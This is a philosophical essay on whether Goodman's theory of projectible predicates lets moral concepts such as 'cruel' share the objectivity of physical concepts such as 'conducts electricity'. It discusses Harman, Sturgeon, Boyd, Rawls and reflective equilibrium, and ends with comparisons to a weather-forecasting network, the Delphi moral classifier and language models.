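If we distinguish a word's standing from a thing's properties, the complaint about "cruel" fails even without a comparison to physics. Tormenting a dog does not become cruel because people have often used the word to make predictions. The comparison with copper makes the mistake easier to see, since few people would think that copper conducts electricity because of how we talk.

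This doesn't change the main disputes about morality. Constructivists and error theorists don't have to appeal to the history of the word "wrong", so the failure of that appeal doesn't affect their views. Mackie's objection that objective values would be strange, for example, doesn't depend on how often people have used a word.

Goodman would not have welcomed this defence. In his 1984 essay, he called the distinction between the world and our versions of it "elusive", so he would have resisted a sharp line between which words are right for emeralds and what emeralds are like.

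### Running the argument backwards

Companions-in-guilt arguments usually end by rejecting a premise of the case against morality. Suppose an error theorist argues that nothing is morally wrong because no reasons apply to people regardless of what they want. Her opponent replies that nobody would then have a reason to believe what the evidence supports, which is absurd, so such reasons must exist. If he is right, her premise is false, and neither morality nor the study of evidence has the alleged fault.

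The defender who uses Goodman's theory keeps the premise that spreads the fault. She insists that "cruel" and "conducts electricity" both owe their projectibility to past human use, and rejects only the claim that this makes a concept less objective. A reader who finds that claim obvious can therefore use her own premises against physics:

1. If dependence on past use stops moral concepts from being objective, it stops physical concepts too.
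2. It does stop moral concepts from being objective.
3. So physical concepts are not objective.

Peter Railton (2003) described a similar choice in *Facts and values*, writing that if we stop treating facts and values as categorically distinct, "we might soften up facts, or harden up values". He chose to harden up values. Goodman's theory does not force either choice, since it implies only that factual and evaluative predicates get their standing in the same way.

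A reader can run the argument backwards, giving up the objectivity of physics, without doubting that copper conducts electricity. She can say that copper conducts, that the claim is well tested, and that our way of sorting things into conductors and insulators is still only one of many that creatures might have used. If running the argument backwards meant doubting that copper conducts, almost nobody would do it, because most people would say they are more certain of that fact than of any philosophical claim about what objectivity requires.

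*Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) shows why someone who works on neural networks might take that view. An adversarial example is an input, such as a photograph, altered slightly so that a network gets it wrong. Some researchers trace these errors to features that networks detect but humans cannot understand. On the paper's reading of Goodman, our preference for "green" may reflect "an arbitrary historical contingency". The paper raises the question of whether deep networks have found a different starting point for science, one that does not depend on humans' evolved sense of similarity.

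If they have, this also threatens the claim that past use matters equally for the physical and moral concepts a network learns. A network that found its own way of sorting materials would not have got that concept from past human projections. It is harder to imagine a network finding its own concept of wrongness without any human judgements to learn from, though a moral realist who thinks careful reasoning can discover moral truths might expect this to be possible. The claim that past use matters equally is most plausible for language models, which learn both kinds of concept from what people have written.

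### Objective in which sense?

Much of the disagreement about the argument comes from the word "objective". The argument is valid only if the word means the same thing in the premise that physical concepts are objective and in the conclusion that past use does not stop moral concepts from being objective. The table shows what happens to the argument under five meanings of the word.

| Meaning of "objective" | Are physical concepts objective? | Result for moral concepts |
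|---|---|---|
| Claims that use the concept are true or false whatever anyone thinks or says | Yes, on the usual view | The complaint about past use fails, but moral truths may depend on minds in another way, or not exist |
| The concept is fit for prediction whatever anyone has said | No, if Goodman is right | They are not objective either, and the argument runs backwards |
| People can get the concept wrong by standards they share | Yes | Yes, but the same goes for chess moves |
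| The concept would appear in any complete science, whoever did the science | Disputed | Probably not |
| The concept gives everyone reasons to act, whatever they want | No | Physics is no use as a companion |

The argument helps the defender most when "objective" is about truth, but even then it shows only that past use is no threat to objectivity. If she calls physics objective in this sense and then draws a conclusion about fitness for prediction, she has changed the meaning of "objective."

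The idea of a science that anyone could reach comes from Bernard Williams and is the main subject of Putnam's *Objectivity and the Science/Ethics Distinction*. Williams accepted that "Peter is cruel" can be true just as "Snow is white" can. But he held that some truths are also "absolute", meaning they describe the world while depending as little as possible on anyone's perspective. "Grass is green" is true but not absolute, because Martians with different eyes might have no use for "green". Williams thought that any competent investigators would eventually agree on the absolute truths, because that is how things are.

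On this view, "cruel" is even less objective than "green". People share much the same interest in sorting things by colour, but Williams thought that words such as "cruel" and "chaste" serve the interests of particular communities, and those interests may conflict. If we trained a language model on the writings of Martians, Williams would expect it to learn an equivalent of "conducts electricity" but not of "green", and he would have even less reason to expect an equivalent of "cruel". So if "objective" means "absolute", past use may explain why all three predicates are projectible for us, but only "conducts electricity" has a further claim to objectivity.

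Putnam rejected the idea of absolute truth. He saw no evidence that science is heading for one final theory. Newton's equations for gravity are still approximately correct, but Einstein's general relativity replaced Newton's picture of what gravity is, and a later theory may replace Einstein's. Putnam also argued that even describing a stone involves choices, since we can treat it as a sum of momentary slices of particles or as a single thing that might have been made of other particles. He thought nothing in the world forces us to pick one description over the other.

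His examples count more strongly against the idea of a final theory than against the objectivity of "conducts electricity". Newton's equations remained good approximations after the theory changed, and Putnam agreed that this sort of knowledge accumulates. A Martian physicist could probably agree with us that copper carries a current much better than rubber while disagreeing about what a current is.

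Putnam's argument about the Aztecs concerns ethics more directly. Williams held that we can call the Aztecs' belief in angry gods false but cannot usefully judge their way of life as a whole, because it is too distant from ours. Putnam replied that the human sacrifices depended on the belief, and he saw no reason why we may call the belief false but not call the practice wrong. Most people who object to human sacrifice would object even if the gods were real, so they do not reject the practice only because it rests on a false belief.

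Putnam concluded that people always judge from a particular place and time, with particular interests, but can still be right that one view is better than another. He called this "objectivity enough". Someone who agrees with him can treat physical and moral concepts alike, but gives up the kind of objectivity that Williams claimed for physics.

### Reasons for belief

The best-known companions-in-guilt argument today uses reasons for belief. Suppose a departure board shows that your train leaves at 08:25. You then have a reason to believe this, whether or not you want to believe it. Philosophers call such a reason categorical. Error theorists often argue that there are no categorical reasons, and their opponents reply that there would then be no categorical reason to believe the error theory.

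Cowie, in *Good News for Moral Error Theorists* (2015), argues that this reply fails. An error theorist already denies that torturing the innocent is wrong, so she can also deny that you have a categorical reason to believe anything about trains. She can still say that the departure board is evidence, in the sense that it makes an 08:25 departure more probable. To block this, her opponent must show that a reason for belief is just this relation between evidence and hypothesis. But that relation is a matter of probability and isn't mysterious. Reasons for belief would then lack the feature that made moral reasons suspicious, so they would no longer be companions in guilt.

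Goodman's theory complicates the idea that evidence is unproblematic. The magistrate's five hundred cases are evidence that the next case will be wrong, but they would equally be evidence that it will be grong if we did not already favour one predicate. Cowie defines evidential support relative to background information, and on Goodman's theory this information includes which predicates people have projected. So an error theorist who relies on evidence also relies on past human use. This need not trouble her, because she objects to reasons that apply to people whatever they want, not to dependence on past use, and Goodman's theory offers no such reasons for belief or action.

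In a 2014 paper, Cowie raised another problem for arguments of this sort. If the companion has some special feature that shows it to be in good standing, and morality lacks that feature, the companion's good standing gives us no reason to think morality is in good standing too. If the companion has no such feature, we don't need it, because we could defend morality directly.

The comparison with copper faces this dilemma. If "conducts electricity" is special because experiments support it, its success does not transfer to "cruel". If experiments make no difference, the defender did not need copper and could have simply pointed out that a word's history does not make things what they are.

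Cosker-Rowland (2015), in *Rescuing Companions in Guilt Arguments*, answered the 2014 paper by arguing that reasons for belief and moral reasons are probably the same relation, applied to different things. If someone is drowning and only I can save her, that is a reason to believe that she will die without my help, and also a reason to save her. Using the word "reason" for both would be odd if they had no more in common than a river bank and a bank that lends money. If they are the same relation, someone who accepts reasons for belief can't reject moral reasons on the ground that the relation is strange. She could complain only that it has more instances than she had thought, which is a weak objection.

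Cosker-Rowland illustrates this with a child. You come home from an island in the South Pacific and find that your young daughter knows how many people live there, when they got the internet and what they like to eat, though you are certain that nobody told her and she never read about it. How she knows is deeply mysterious, but after she has got all these facts right, you should be less sceptical about her next answer about the island. You should still doubt a stranger who claims to know your future.

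The child example suggests a reply to Cowie's dilemma for the argument from Goodman. If past use makes "conducts electricity" projectible without making it any less objective, the same should be true of "cruel". The comparison with copper is quite strong here, because on Goodman's theory the relation between use and projectibility is the same in both cases. But that relation holds between a word and its history, while Cosker-Rowland's relation is what makes something a moral reason. Accepting that past use does not undermine objectivity therefore does not commit anyone to moral reasons, just as trusting the girl about the island does not commit you to trusting the stranger.

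Cosker-Rowland's reply also assumes, as Cowie had granted in 2014, that reasons for belief are no easier to explain in terms of ordinary facts than moral reasons are. *Good News for Moral Error Theorists* denies this, suggesting that reasons for belief might reduce to facts about probability. Someone who thinks both kinds of reason would be equally strange can also reject both. *No Perils of Rejecting the Parity Argument* (2025) defends this position and concludes that the usual objections will not persuade people who already doubt that there are any categorical norms.

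### Emeralds on the Effective Altruism Forum

An exchange on the Effective Altruism Forum in June 2025 comes closer to Goodman's riddle than any of these papers. It began with a post in *Debate* by the blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2025), who defended moral realism partly by comparing moral facts with facts about logic and about what it is reasonable to believe. The post does not mention emeralds, but the philosopher Richard Y Chappell, also a realist, brought them up in the comments in reply to Peter Wildeford.

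Wildeford held that every "should" is relative to a goal. On his view, we should believe what the evidence supports if we want accurate beliefs, and we should reduce suffering if we care about suffering, but there is no further fact about which goals to have. Chappell asked him whether there is a fact about what it is reasonable to expect of future emeralds, and wrote that norms for reasoning about the future seem no less mysterious than norms for action. Wildeford answered that beliefs have a built-in goal of representing reality accurately, whereas morality has no built-in goal.

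Chappell replied that this does not separate "green" from "grue", because people who project either word are trying to be accurate. He asked Wildeford to imagine that every emerald discovered after 2030 turns out to be blue. He thought it would still have been reasonable in 2025 to expect green emeralds and unreasonable to expect grue ones. The truth about the emeralds cannot explain this difference, since the people who expected grue ones would have been right, and Chappell wanted to know what else could explain it.

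Wildeford conceded that he had to treat standards of reasonable belief as relative to goals too, though he thought the goal of accuracy was so widely shared that it feels unconditional. He later added that the companions-in-guilt argument fails because nobody can debate without using standards of reasoning, while we can describe worlds with very different moral standards without contradicting ourselves. This difference is real, but it does not answer the question about emeralds, because a grue-speaker can also debate and can describe our habit of projecting "green" as one of several possible standards.

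Neither Chappell nor Wildeford mentioned Goodman or entrenchment, but Goodman's theory provides an answer to Chappell's question. On this theory, it was reasonable in 2025 to expect green emeralds because people had long made predictions with "green" and not with "grue". Goodman would also agree with Chappell that the expectation could be reasonable and turn out false. But Goodman's answer suits Wildeford better, because it makes the standard depend on what people have done. If moral norms also depend on past practice, they may be no more mysterious than norms for predicting the colour of emeralds, but they lack the independence from us that Chappell wanted to show.

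Chappell considered a similar view, on which we project "green", the grue-speaker projects "grue", and there is nothing more to say. He rejected it as a radical form of scepticism. Goodman would have said that our practice makes "green" right and "grue" wrong. To keep his realism, Chappell has to say that something other than our practice favours "green", perhaps a natural property in Lewis's sense. He can then still compare morality with induction, but he has rejected the first premise of the argument from Goodman.

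## Does the world test physical concepts in a way it does not test moral ones?

Most people would say they trust physics because physicists test their claims and drop the ones that fail, not because its words have been in use for a long time. Goodman's theory leaves room for this answer, because past use only decides between hypotheses that no examined case has contradicted. The main objection to the comparison between physics and morals is that observation removes false hypotheses about copper, while nothing comparable removes false hypotheses about right and wrong. If that is right, the two kinds of concept are alike only in how we choose between the hypotheses that remain.

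### What would count as a violation

Gemmologists define emerald as the green variety of the mineral beryl, and they call blue beryl aquamarine. If a miner dug up a blue "emerald", they would reclassify it and keep the generalisation "All emeralds are green". To test that generalisation, we have to identify emeralds in some other way, for example by the mine they come from. "All copper conducts electricity" does not have this problem, because chemists identify copper by the 29 protons in each nucleus and can then measure whether a sample conducts.

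"All acts of gratuitous cruelty are wrong" has a worse version of the emerald problem. Someone who thinks a painful act was permissible will usually deny that it was gratuitous, or that it was cruel, rather than report a counterexample. We can open this generalisation to counterexamples too, by describing the act more neutrally as burning a live cat for fun. A counterexample would then be a case of burning a live cat for fun that was not wrong, but it is hard to say how anyone would discover one. Learning that the cat was already dead would show only that the act was of a different kind.

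People do give up moral generalisations because of particular cases. Gilbert Harman (1977), in *Ethics and observation*, tests the principle that we should always choose to have five people alive and one dead rather than the reverse. A doctor who can save either one badly injured patient or five others should save the five, which fits the principle. But if five patients each need a different organ and a healthy man is a match for all of them, the principle implies that the doctor should cut him up for his organs, and almost everyone then rejects the principle.

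This meets Goodman's definition of a violated hypothesis, provided that people's judgement about Room 306 is true. But that judgement was about an imagined case. Physicists also run thought experiments, as Harman notes, relying on a sense of what should happen that they have developed through long work with their theories. They can then do the experiment. If a hospital actually killed the man in Room 306, we would find out whether the five patients recovered, but we would be no better placed to judge whether killing him was wrong.

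| Hypothesis | A violation would be | How people would find it |
|---|---|---|
| All copper conducts electricity | A piece of copper that does not conduct | By measuring the current |
| People who are cruel to their dogs are cruel to their children | Someone who is cruel to his dog and kind to his children | By watching how he treats them |
| It is always right to save five at the cost of one | A case where doing so is wrong | By judging the case |
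| Burning a live cat for fun is always wrong | A case where doing so is permissible | By judging the case |

Many past predictions that used "cruel" are like the second row. An advice columnist who expects a man to be cruel to his wife because he was cruel to his dog can be mistaken, and she will find out the same way as anyone else who predicts behaviour. So the objection has much less force against "cruel", when it is used to predict what people do, than against "wrong".

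If Goodman's time t is midnight tonight, a green emerald dug up tomorrow will falsify "All emeralds are grue", and a colour meter will show that it matches the old ones. Someone who projects "grong" expects acts of torment first examined tomorrow to be permissible. Tomorrow he sees a boy burn a cat, and everyone around him calls it wrong. He expected the same injuries to the cat as they did. He differs from them only in his verdict, and no instrument will show him that he is mistaken.

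### Harman on the cat and the proton

Harman accepts that all observation depends on theory, in ethics as well as in physics. To see children setting fire to a cat, you need to know what children, cats and fire are, and if you also have moral views, you may immediately see that the act is wrong. He thinks physical and moral observations differ in what we have to assume to explain them.

A physicist sees a trail in a cloud chamber, a sealed box of vapour in which charged particles leave visible trails, and thinks, "There goes a proton." The fact that she had this thought supports her theory only if the best explanation of why she had it includes a proton that caused the trail. If her training and expectations would explain the thought equally well, it is not evidence of a proton.

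Suppose you see some children set a cat on fire and you think, "That's wrong." To explain why you thought so, we need to assume that the children set fire to the cat and that you have a certain moral outlook. Harman thinks we do not need to add that the act really was wrong. An assumption about moral facts, he writes, "would seem to be totally irrelevant" to the explanation.

He points out that "your observation" can mean either what you observed, namely that the act is wrong, or the event of your thinking so. A moral principle, such as that causing unnecessary suffering is wrong, may well explain why the act is wrong, but it does not seem to explain why you had the thought. In physics, by contrast, the theory explains the proton, which explains the trail, which explains the physicist's thought.

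Mathematics seems to be a useful companion for morality here, because numbers can't be observed either. Harman replies that scientists use mathematics to explain their observations, so those observations support it indirectly. He finds no similar use for purely moral assumptions.

Harman does not conclude that there are no moral facts. In the next chapter, he says we can have evidence for some claims that do not help explain observations. Facts about the average American never explain what we observe any particular American do, yet we can learn about the average by studying particular Americans. If moral facts consisted in ordinary facts in a similar way, we could have evidence for them too. Harman therefore challenges the realist to show either that moral facts explain something or that they consist in facts that do.

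### What if the act had not been wrong?

The philosopher Nicholas Sturgeon replied that moral facts explain a great deal. He proposed a test, described in a course handout from MIT OpenCourseWare (2009). We suppose that an assumption is false and ask what changes. If the fact we wanted to explain would then not have occurred, or would have been harder to explain, the assumption is relevant to explaining it.

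Sturgeon assumes for the sake of argument that there are moral facts, and asks whether they pass. One of his examples is Hitler's moral depravity. If Hitler had not been morally depraved, he would not have ordered the extermination of millions, so his depravity is relevant to explaining the order. Sturgeon's other examples include the rise of opposition to slavery. Pomona College's *Ethical Theory Spring 2021* (2021) discusses his suggestion that the movement arose when and where it did partly because slavery in the Americas was worse than earlier forms.

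We can apply the test to the burning cat in two ways, and they give different results:

- **We change whatever made the act wrong.** Burning a cat for fun is wrong, so if the children's act had not been wrong, they must have been doing something else, such as brushing the cat. You would then not have thought, "That's wrong." Wrongness passes the test.
- **We keep the act as it was and change only the moral truth.** We imagine that burning cats for fun is permissible. You would still have thought that the act was wrong, because your moral outlook would be the same. Wrongness fails the test.

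Sturgeon grants the second result but says that protons fail in the same way. If the physicist's theory were badly mistaken and trails like this one had nothing to do with protons, she would still have thought, "There goes a proton." So moral and physical facts are both relevant on one reading of the test and both irrelevant on the other, and ethics has no special problem.

The test is easy to pass on the first reading, though. Imagine a village where people believe that anyone who torments an animal falls under a curse. When the villagers see the children burn the cat, they think the children are cursed. If we assume for the sake of argument that curses exist and fall on all tormentors and nobody else, then curses pass the test. Had the children not been cursed, they would not have burned the cat, and the villagers would not have thought them cursed. The curse passes only because we have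 assumed that it always accompanies cruelty, and the cruelty explains everything the curse seems to explain. Sturgeon could accept this and say he was showing only that Harman has given us no reason to think moral facts irrelevant unless we already doubt that there are any. That seems right, but it doesn't show that wrongness explains anything.

The comparison is also not quite equal on the second reading. A physicist who had badly misread her particle trails could bend the particles' paths with a magnet and calculate their masses, and eventually her results would conflict. A community with a badly mistaken moral theory could go on judging cases involving cats and patients for centuries without a similar conflict, unless its mistake had effects that people could observe.

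Leiter (2001) argues that Harman and Sturgeon focused the debate on the wrong question. For a realist, moral facts must appear in our best explanation of the world, not just be relevant to some explanation. A historian might explain the rise of opposition to slavery by pointing to the brutality of plantations, the separation of families, and changes in religion and trade. The realist has to show that the historian would understand these events better by adding that slavery was unjust. The realist might say that "unjust" picks out something that plantations, serfdom and debt bondage have in common, which a list of separate cruelties would miss.

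Sinclair (2011), in *The explanationist argument for moral realism*, accepts that some moral explanations are good but denies that realism follows. He argues that, strictly speaking, predicates rather than properties appear in explanations, and that a predicate can be useful in an explanation without referring to a moral property. On his view, a biographer may be right to say that a dictator killed his rivals because he was cruel, but that leaves open what, if anything, "cruel" refers to.

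### Is explanation the right test?

Other philosophers think Harman asked for too much. In *Of Goodness and Healthiness*, Bloomfield (1997) observes that a physiologist could explain how someone jogged a mile using only muscles, nerves and oxygen, without mentioning that the jogger was healthy. Few people would conclude from this that nobody is healthy. You also couldn't strictly prove that other people's minds are needed to explain their observed behaviour.

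Bloomfield prefers a looser test from Crispin Wright, based on what a property can help to explain apart from our beliefs about it. Health does well on this test, since it helps to explain who can run a marathon. Unlike politeness, it also doesn't depend on what people accept. Putting elbows on the table would stop being impolite if everyone came to accept it, but no agreement could make a man healthy in the middle of a heart attack. Bloomfield argues that goodness is like health. Cruelty plausibly passes Wright's test too, because an owner's cruelty explains why his dog cowers when he comes in. It is less clear what the wrongness of his conduct explains, other than people's opinion of it.

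Geoffrey Sayre-McCord doubts that moral concepts get their standing from passing such tests. In *'Good' On Twin Earth* (1997), he compares moral words with words for natural kinds, such as "gold". In both cases, people's current beliefs do not settle what the word applies to, so a whole community can be wrong. Chemists can correct us about gold, but no science has the same authority over "just". We revise our views about justice by improving our moral theory.

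Suppose sociologists discovered a type of institution that causes riots wherever it exists. They would have found a kind that matters for explaining riots, but we could call it injustice only if we had moral reasons to do so. An institution might cause riots because it treats people unfairly, or because it takes away an unfair privilege. Sayre-McCord still holds that evidence of a causal role becomes relevant once a moral theory has independent support.

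*Moral Theory and Explanatory Impotence* turns Harman's demand on itself. We are supposed to believe in protons because they belong to the best explanation of what physicists observe, which assumes that some explanations really are better than others. But a physicist's training and tastes are enough to explain why she prefers a simple theory to a complicated one, without adding that simple theories really are better. By Harman's standard, then, we have no evidence that any explanation is better than another, and without that judgement we cannot apply the standard. This is also a companions-in-guilt argument, but it does not depend on Goodman. *Making Sense of Explanatory Objections to Moral Realism* considers several reasons for demanding that moral facts explain something and reaches the related conclusion that none of them reveals a special problem for realism.

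Sayre-McCord's argument gives a good reason not to treat explanatory power as the only thing that can justify using a concept. But it does not give "wrong" the same standing as "conducts electricity", because he agrees that we settle what the two apply to by different kinds of inquiry, only one of which belongs to science. A defender who follows him can still claim that people may be wrong about morality, but she can't support this by pointing to similarities between moral and physical concepts.

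### Boyd on words that fit the world

In *How to Be a Moral Realist*, Richard Boyd (1988) describes two ways to narrow the gap between science and ethics. One is to show that science has the features that make people suspicious of ethics, such as dependence on values or social conventions. The other, which Boyd follows, is to show that moral inquiry is more objective and more open to testing than people suppose. The argument from Goodman is of the first kind, since according to it "conducts electricity" has the same dependence on past use that seemed to discredit "cruel".

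Boyd starts from the fact that scientists' methods depend heavily on the theories they already hold. Scientists often change how they measure something because of a new theory. For example, physicists corrected the readings of gas thermometers once they understood how real gases depart from the ideal gas law. If theories were only conventions, it would be puzzling that such corrections made later predictions more accurate. His explanation is that the theories are approximately true. A better theory leads to better methods of measurement, which lead to a still better theory.

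He explains projectibility in the same spirit. A word is good for prediction when it groups things that share an underlying causal structure. Pieces of copper conduct electricity similarly because their electrons are arranged in the same way. People adjust their words to fit such groupings, partly because predictions that use badly fitting words fail. When people classed whales as fish, for example, they were liable to make false predictions about how whales breathe and feed their young. So a word has a long record of use mainly because it fits the world. Goodman held the reverse, that classes become right for prediction because people keep projecting them.

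Boyd's theory of reference, which *A Simple Escape from Moral Twin Earth* quotes and defends, works similarly. Roughly, a word refers to a kind when, over time, causal processes tend to make what people say with the word approximately true of that kind.

Boyd applies all this to goodness, which he identifies with a cluster of things that satisfy important human needs, such as friendship, mutual respect and control over one's own life. They form a cluster because, in the right conditions, they support one another. People who respect each other find it easier to be friends, for instance. We can then learn which things belong to the cluster by seeing how people live. A student paper on MIT OpenCourseWare (2015) quotes his view that observation plays the same role in moral inquiry as in any other inquiry about people. Moral intuitions, like an experienced doctor's hunches, are worth trusting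 only if the beliefs behind them are roughly true.

On this view, the world tests some moral hypotheses. Defenders of American slavery often claimed that it was good for the enslaved. Thousands risked their lives to escape, and former slaves described what had been done to them. If what is good for people depends on their needs, these facts violate the hypothesis as clearly as a copper sample that didn't conduct electricity would violate the hypothesis that all copper does.

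Someone who defends moral concepts in this way has to give up the first premise of the argument from Goodman, that past use makes a predicate projectible. Her conclusion is stronger, because truths about human needs don't depend on how anyone talks. But a history of projection is no longer enough, so she has to show for each moral word that something in the world unites the things it applies to.

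Yasenchuk (1995), in *A Critique of Assimilative Moral Realism*, argues that we cannot test moral principles empirically in the indirect way that Boyd and his allies propose. We can observe that people with more control over their lives are healthier and happier, but we would not observe that goodness consists in meeting human needs. Someone who thinks that obedience to God matters more could accept all the same observations.

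Terence Horgan and Mark Timmons raised another objection by imagining a Moral Twin Earth, a planet like ours where people's use of "good" responds to a different property. Boyd's theory of reference seems to imply that their word and ours refer to different things. If so, we aren't contradicting them when they call a lie good and we deny it, although we seem to be. Sayre-McCord answers that both communities may be talking about a single moral kind, even if different natural properties guide their use of the word. *A Simple Escape from Moral Twin Earth* defends Boyd by arguing that his critics overlook a condition about knowledge in his theory.

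According to Boyd (1991), Ian Hacking thinks it is misleading to say that nature defines any category of people, because how we classify people changes how they see themselves and behave. A boy whose teachers call him cruel may start to act cruelly, whereas copper is unaffected by what chemists call it. This difference is real, but it doesn't show that cruelty is a fiction, because the teachers' label is one more cause of the boy's behaviour, and a psychologist can study its effects along with those of the other causes.

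Someone who is a realist about science but not about morality accepts Boyd's account of copper and rejects his account of wrongness. She thinks the long history of "conducts electricity" is evidence of a structure that conductors share, whereas the history of "wrong" reflects only shared human reactions and the need for rules to live by. This position fits Harman's examples well. But she still has to explain what makes one scientific explanation better than another, and she has to be more of a realist about "cruel" than about "wrong", because "cruel" helps to predict behaviour.

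### A weather model, a moral classifier and a language model

Some neural networks are trained and tested more directly than others against the things their concepts are about. In February 2025, the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts began running a neural network called AIFS alongside its physics-based model. AIFS learned from decades of atmospheric records. It takes the state of the atmosphere now and six hours ago, predicts the state six hours ahead, and repeats the step to forecast further ahead. At launch, the Centre reported that AIFS beat physics-based models on many measures, by up to 20 per cent.

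Forecasters score a weather model against measurements made after it issues its forecast. Imagine a network that had learned to forecast normally until the end of 2026 and to swap high and low pressure afterwards. No data from before the switch could reveal the flaw, but on New Year's Day 2027, barometer readings all over the world would contradict its forecasts.

Past use still matters for the weather model. People chose to describe the atmosphere by temperature, pressure, humidity and wind, and meteorologists produce the training records by combining measurements with a physical model. But once these quantities are chosen, people's opinions have no effect on the score. Even if every forecaster expected a dry day, it could still rain. So the parity with moral concepts holds only for the choice of what to measure and predict.

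Delphi is a neural network that classifies moral judgements. Liwei Jiang and colleagues released it in 2021 and described it in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2025. They further trained a language model on about 1.7 million human moral judgements so that it would predict the judgements of participants in the United States. It can handle some subtle cases. For example, it classifies helping a friend as acceptable, but not helping a friend spread fake news. In the researchers' tests, people agreed with more than 90 per cent of its answers. The researchers also reported that it had social biases and limited awareness of other cultures.

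Testing can expose errors in Delphi's answers, but only where they differ from people's judgements. Suppose Jiang and colleagues had collected their judgements from the crowds who enjoyed bear-baiting in Elizabethan London. A network trained on these would have classed bear-baiting as acceptable, and it could have scored just as well if the same crowds had rated its answers. No later measurement would have exposed the mistake, if it was one. Harman could point out that we can explain everything Delphi does by what its annotators thought, without assuming that any of them were right.

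A follower of Boyd would answer that annotators call dog-fighting wrong partly because it harms dogs, so Delphi responds to that harm indirectly, much as a student learns about protons from a physicist. The annotators could see or imagine the harm, but the dispute is over whether they were also responding to the wrongness of causing it.

The makers of a network trained to recognise green things from photographs that people have labelled also score it against human judgements, as Delphi's makers do, but they could check the labels with a spectrometer. So Delphi's moral concepts are on a par only with other concepts learned from human labels. This parity supports only shared-standard objectivity, because scoring against human judgements cannot show that the whole group was mistaken.

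For a language model trained only on text, physical and moral concepts are much closer to full parity. The training program scores "Copper conducts electricity" and "Tormenting a dog is wrong" in the same way, by how well the model predicted the words a person wrote. The model has never had contact with a wire or a dog. If all its sources had called copper an insulator, it would have learned to say so, and nothing in its training would have corrected it.

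The people who wrote the model's training text had been in contact with both copper and cruelty. If an electrician's manual had said that copper does not conduct, somebody would have got a shock and complained, so the text contains the results of many tests on copper. It also contains the results of tests on cruelty, since people have watched what happens to animals and children who suffer it. Harman disagrees with Sturgeon and Boyd about whether moral facts help explain what people observe, and the same disagreement applies to whether the text contains test results for "wrong". We explain why the model calls tormenting a dog wrong by citing what people wrote, but we still have to ask whether the best explanation of what they wrote includes the fact that it is wrong. The model therefore learns "copper" and "wrong" in the same way, but we may not have the same reasons to trust what it has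 learned about each.

Few current models learn from text alone. Developers also train them on images and reward them for writing code that passes tests when a computer runs it. Whether the code passes does not depend on what people expected. But developers usually correct a model's moral answers with human ratings or written principles. The further training goes beyond text, the more a model's physical concepts will resemble the weather model's, while its moral concepts will remain closer to Delphi's.

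## What do constructivists and irrealists conclude from the parity?

Sturgeon and Boyd defended moral concepts by arguing that moral facts help to explain what people observe. Constructivists and irrealists don't need that argument, because they don't think an objective concept must correspond to something independent of all human practice. They can accept that "conducts electricity" and "cruel" both depend on what people have done, and change what "objective" means for both. Irrealism is Goodman's name for his later view that there is no ready-made world apart from the versions people make, though those versions can be right or wrong.

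### Adjusting rules and judgements to each other

Goodman's account of justification already relied on practice alone. We justify rules by their fit with the inferences we accept, and inferences by their fit with the rules. When a rule and an inference conflict, we give up whichever we are less willing to keep. Goodman admitted that this is circular, but he thought the circle was harmless because we can revise either the rules or the inferences.

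If a gambler sees a roulette wheel stop on red six times, she might infer that black is now more likely. If she also accepts the rule that earlier spins don't affect later ones, she will drop the inference when she notices the conflict. In other cases the rule has to change. For example, the rule that every true case of a hypothesis makes it more credible sounds right. But if doctors measured a man at 2.98 metres, he would be a true case of "All men are shorter than three metres" and yet make that hypothesis less credible, because his height shows how tall men can grow. Most people would trust that judgement and amend the rule.

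In *Ways of Worldmaking* (1978), Goodman described the justification of induction as "a mutual adjustment between rules and practice", together with a way of telling projectible predicates from the rest. John Rawls had already applied the method to ethics in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), where he credited Goodman with it in a footnote and called the state it aims at "reflective equilibrium".

Rawls began with considered judgements, which are moral judgements that people make calmly, confidently and with nothing to gain, such as the judgement that slavery is unjust. We then look for principles that would lead us to these judgements, and revise one or the other when they conflict. The principle that a society should maximise its total welfare would permit slavery if the owners gained more than the slaves lost, and most people would rather give up the principle. But a principle can also change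 a judgement. Someone who thinks that gifted people deserve whatever they can earn may reconsider when she notices that nobody deserves the gifts she was born with.

A defender of moral concepts can make a comparison that doesn't depend on entrenchment. If moral principles are suspect because we support them with judgements that we can also revise in light of them, then the rules of logic and induction are suspect too.

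Stephen Stich and Richard Nisbett objected in 1980 that bad rules can also be in equilibrium. Plenty of gamblers would, on reflection, endorse the rule that black is due after a run of reds, and their inferences agree with that rule but are still bad. A follower of Goodman can answer that these gamblers stopped reflecting too soon. In a *wide* reflective equilibrium, an idea that Rawls introduced and Norman Daniels developed, people also weigh their judgements and principles against rival theories and everything else they know. A gambler who did this would compare her rule with probability theory and the casino's records, and she would find from ten thousand recorded spins that black is no more common after six reds. People who disagree about justice can consult rival theories too, but they have no record of outcomes to use in the same way.

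### Right versions without a ready-made world

*Ways of Worldmaking* extends this approach from inference to everything that people describe or depict. "The sun always moves" and "The sun never moves" are both true, each under its own frame of reference. Even if one world lies behind both, we can't describe it without using some frame. Goodman concluded that we can't test a version by comparing it with an undescribed world, and that for many purposes we can treat right versions as our worlds. Physics is one version among many, alongside those of biologists and of painters such as Van Gogh.

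The encyclopedia entry *Goodman, Nelson Henry* calls the result a "radically pluralist form of constructivism" and traces it to his early work on induction. Kammer (2020), in *Qu'est-ce qui compte comme une version du monde ?*, describes irrealism as more an attitude than a thesis, a lack of interest in any theory that claims to describe the one true world.

Goodman called his position "a radical relativism under rigorous restraints", and the restraints vary with the kind of version. A right deductive argument must be valid and have true premises. A right inductive argument must also take in all the available evidence and use projectible predicates. A tailor's swatch must be a fair sample, cut to show the pattern of the cloth. A system of categories is neither true nor false, but it can be right if it fits our practice of sorting and predicting.

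In one of Goodman's stories, a guard has orders to shoot any captive who moves. He immediately shoots them all and explains that they were moving rapidly around the sun. His explanation is true, but he has used the wrong frame of reference. Goodman compared this mistake to projecting "grue". In both cases our practice makes one scheme right and the other wrong, and Goodman insisted that rightness can be relative to a system without being subjective.

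Goodman also pointed out that a version we accept can turn out to be wrong, because it may pass every test now and fail one later. He took total and permanent acceptability to be enough for rightness, though nobody can ever establish that a version has it. Permanent acceptability is more demanding than shared-standard objectivity, because a whole community could agree on something that would not survive further testing. Goodman was dissatisfied with this discussion and replaced it with a very different one in a 1988 book with Catherine Elgin.

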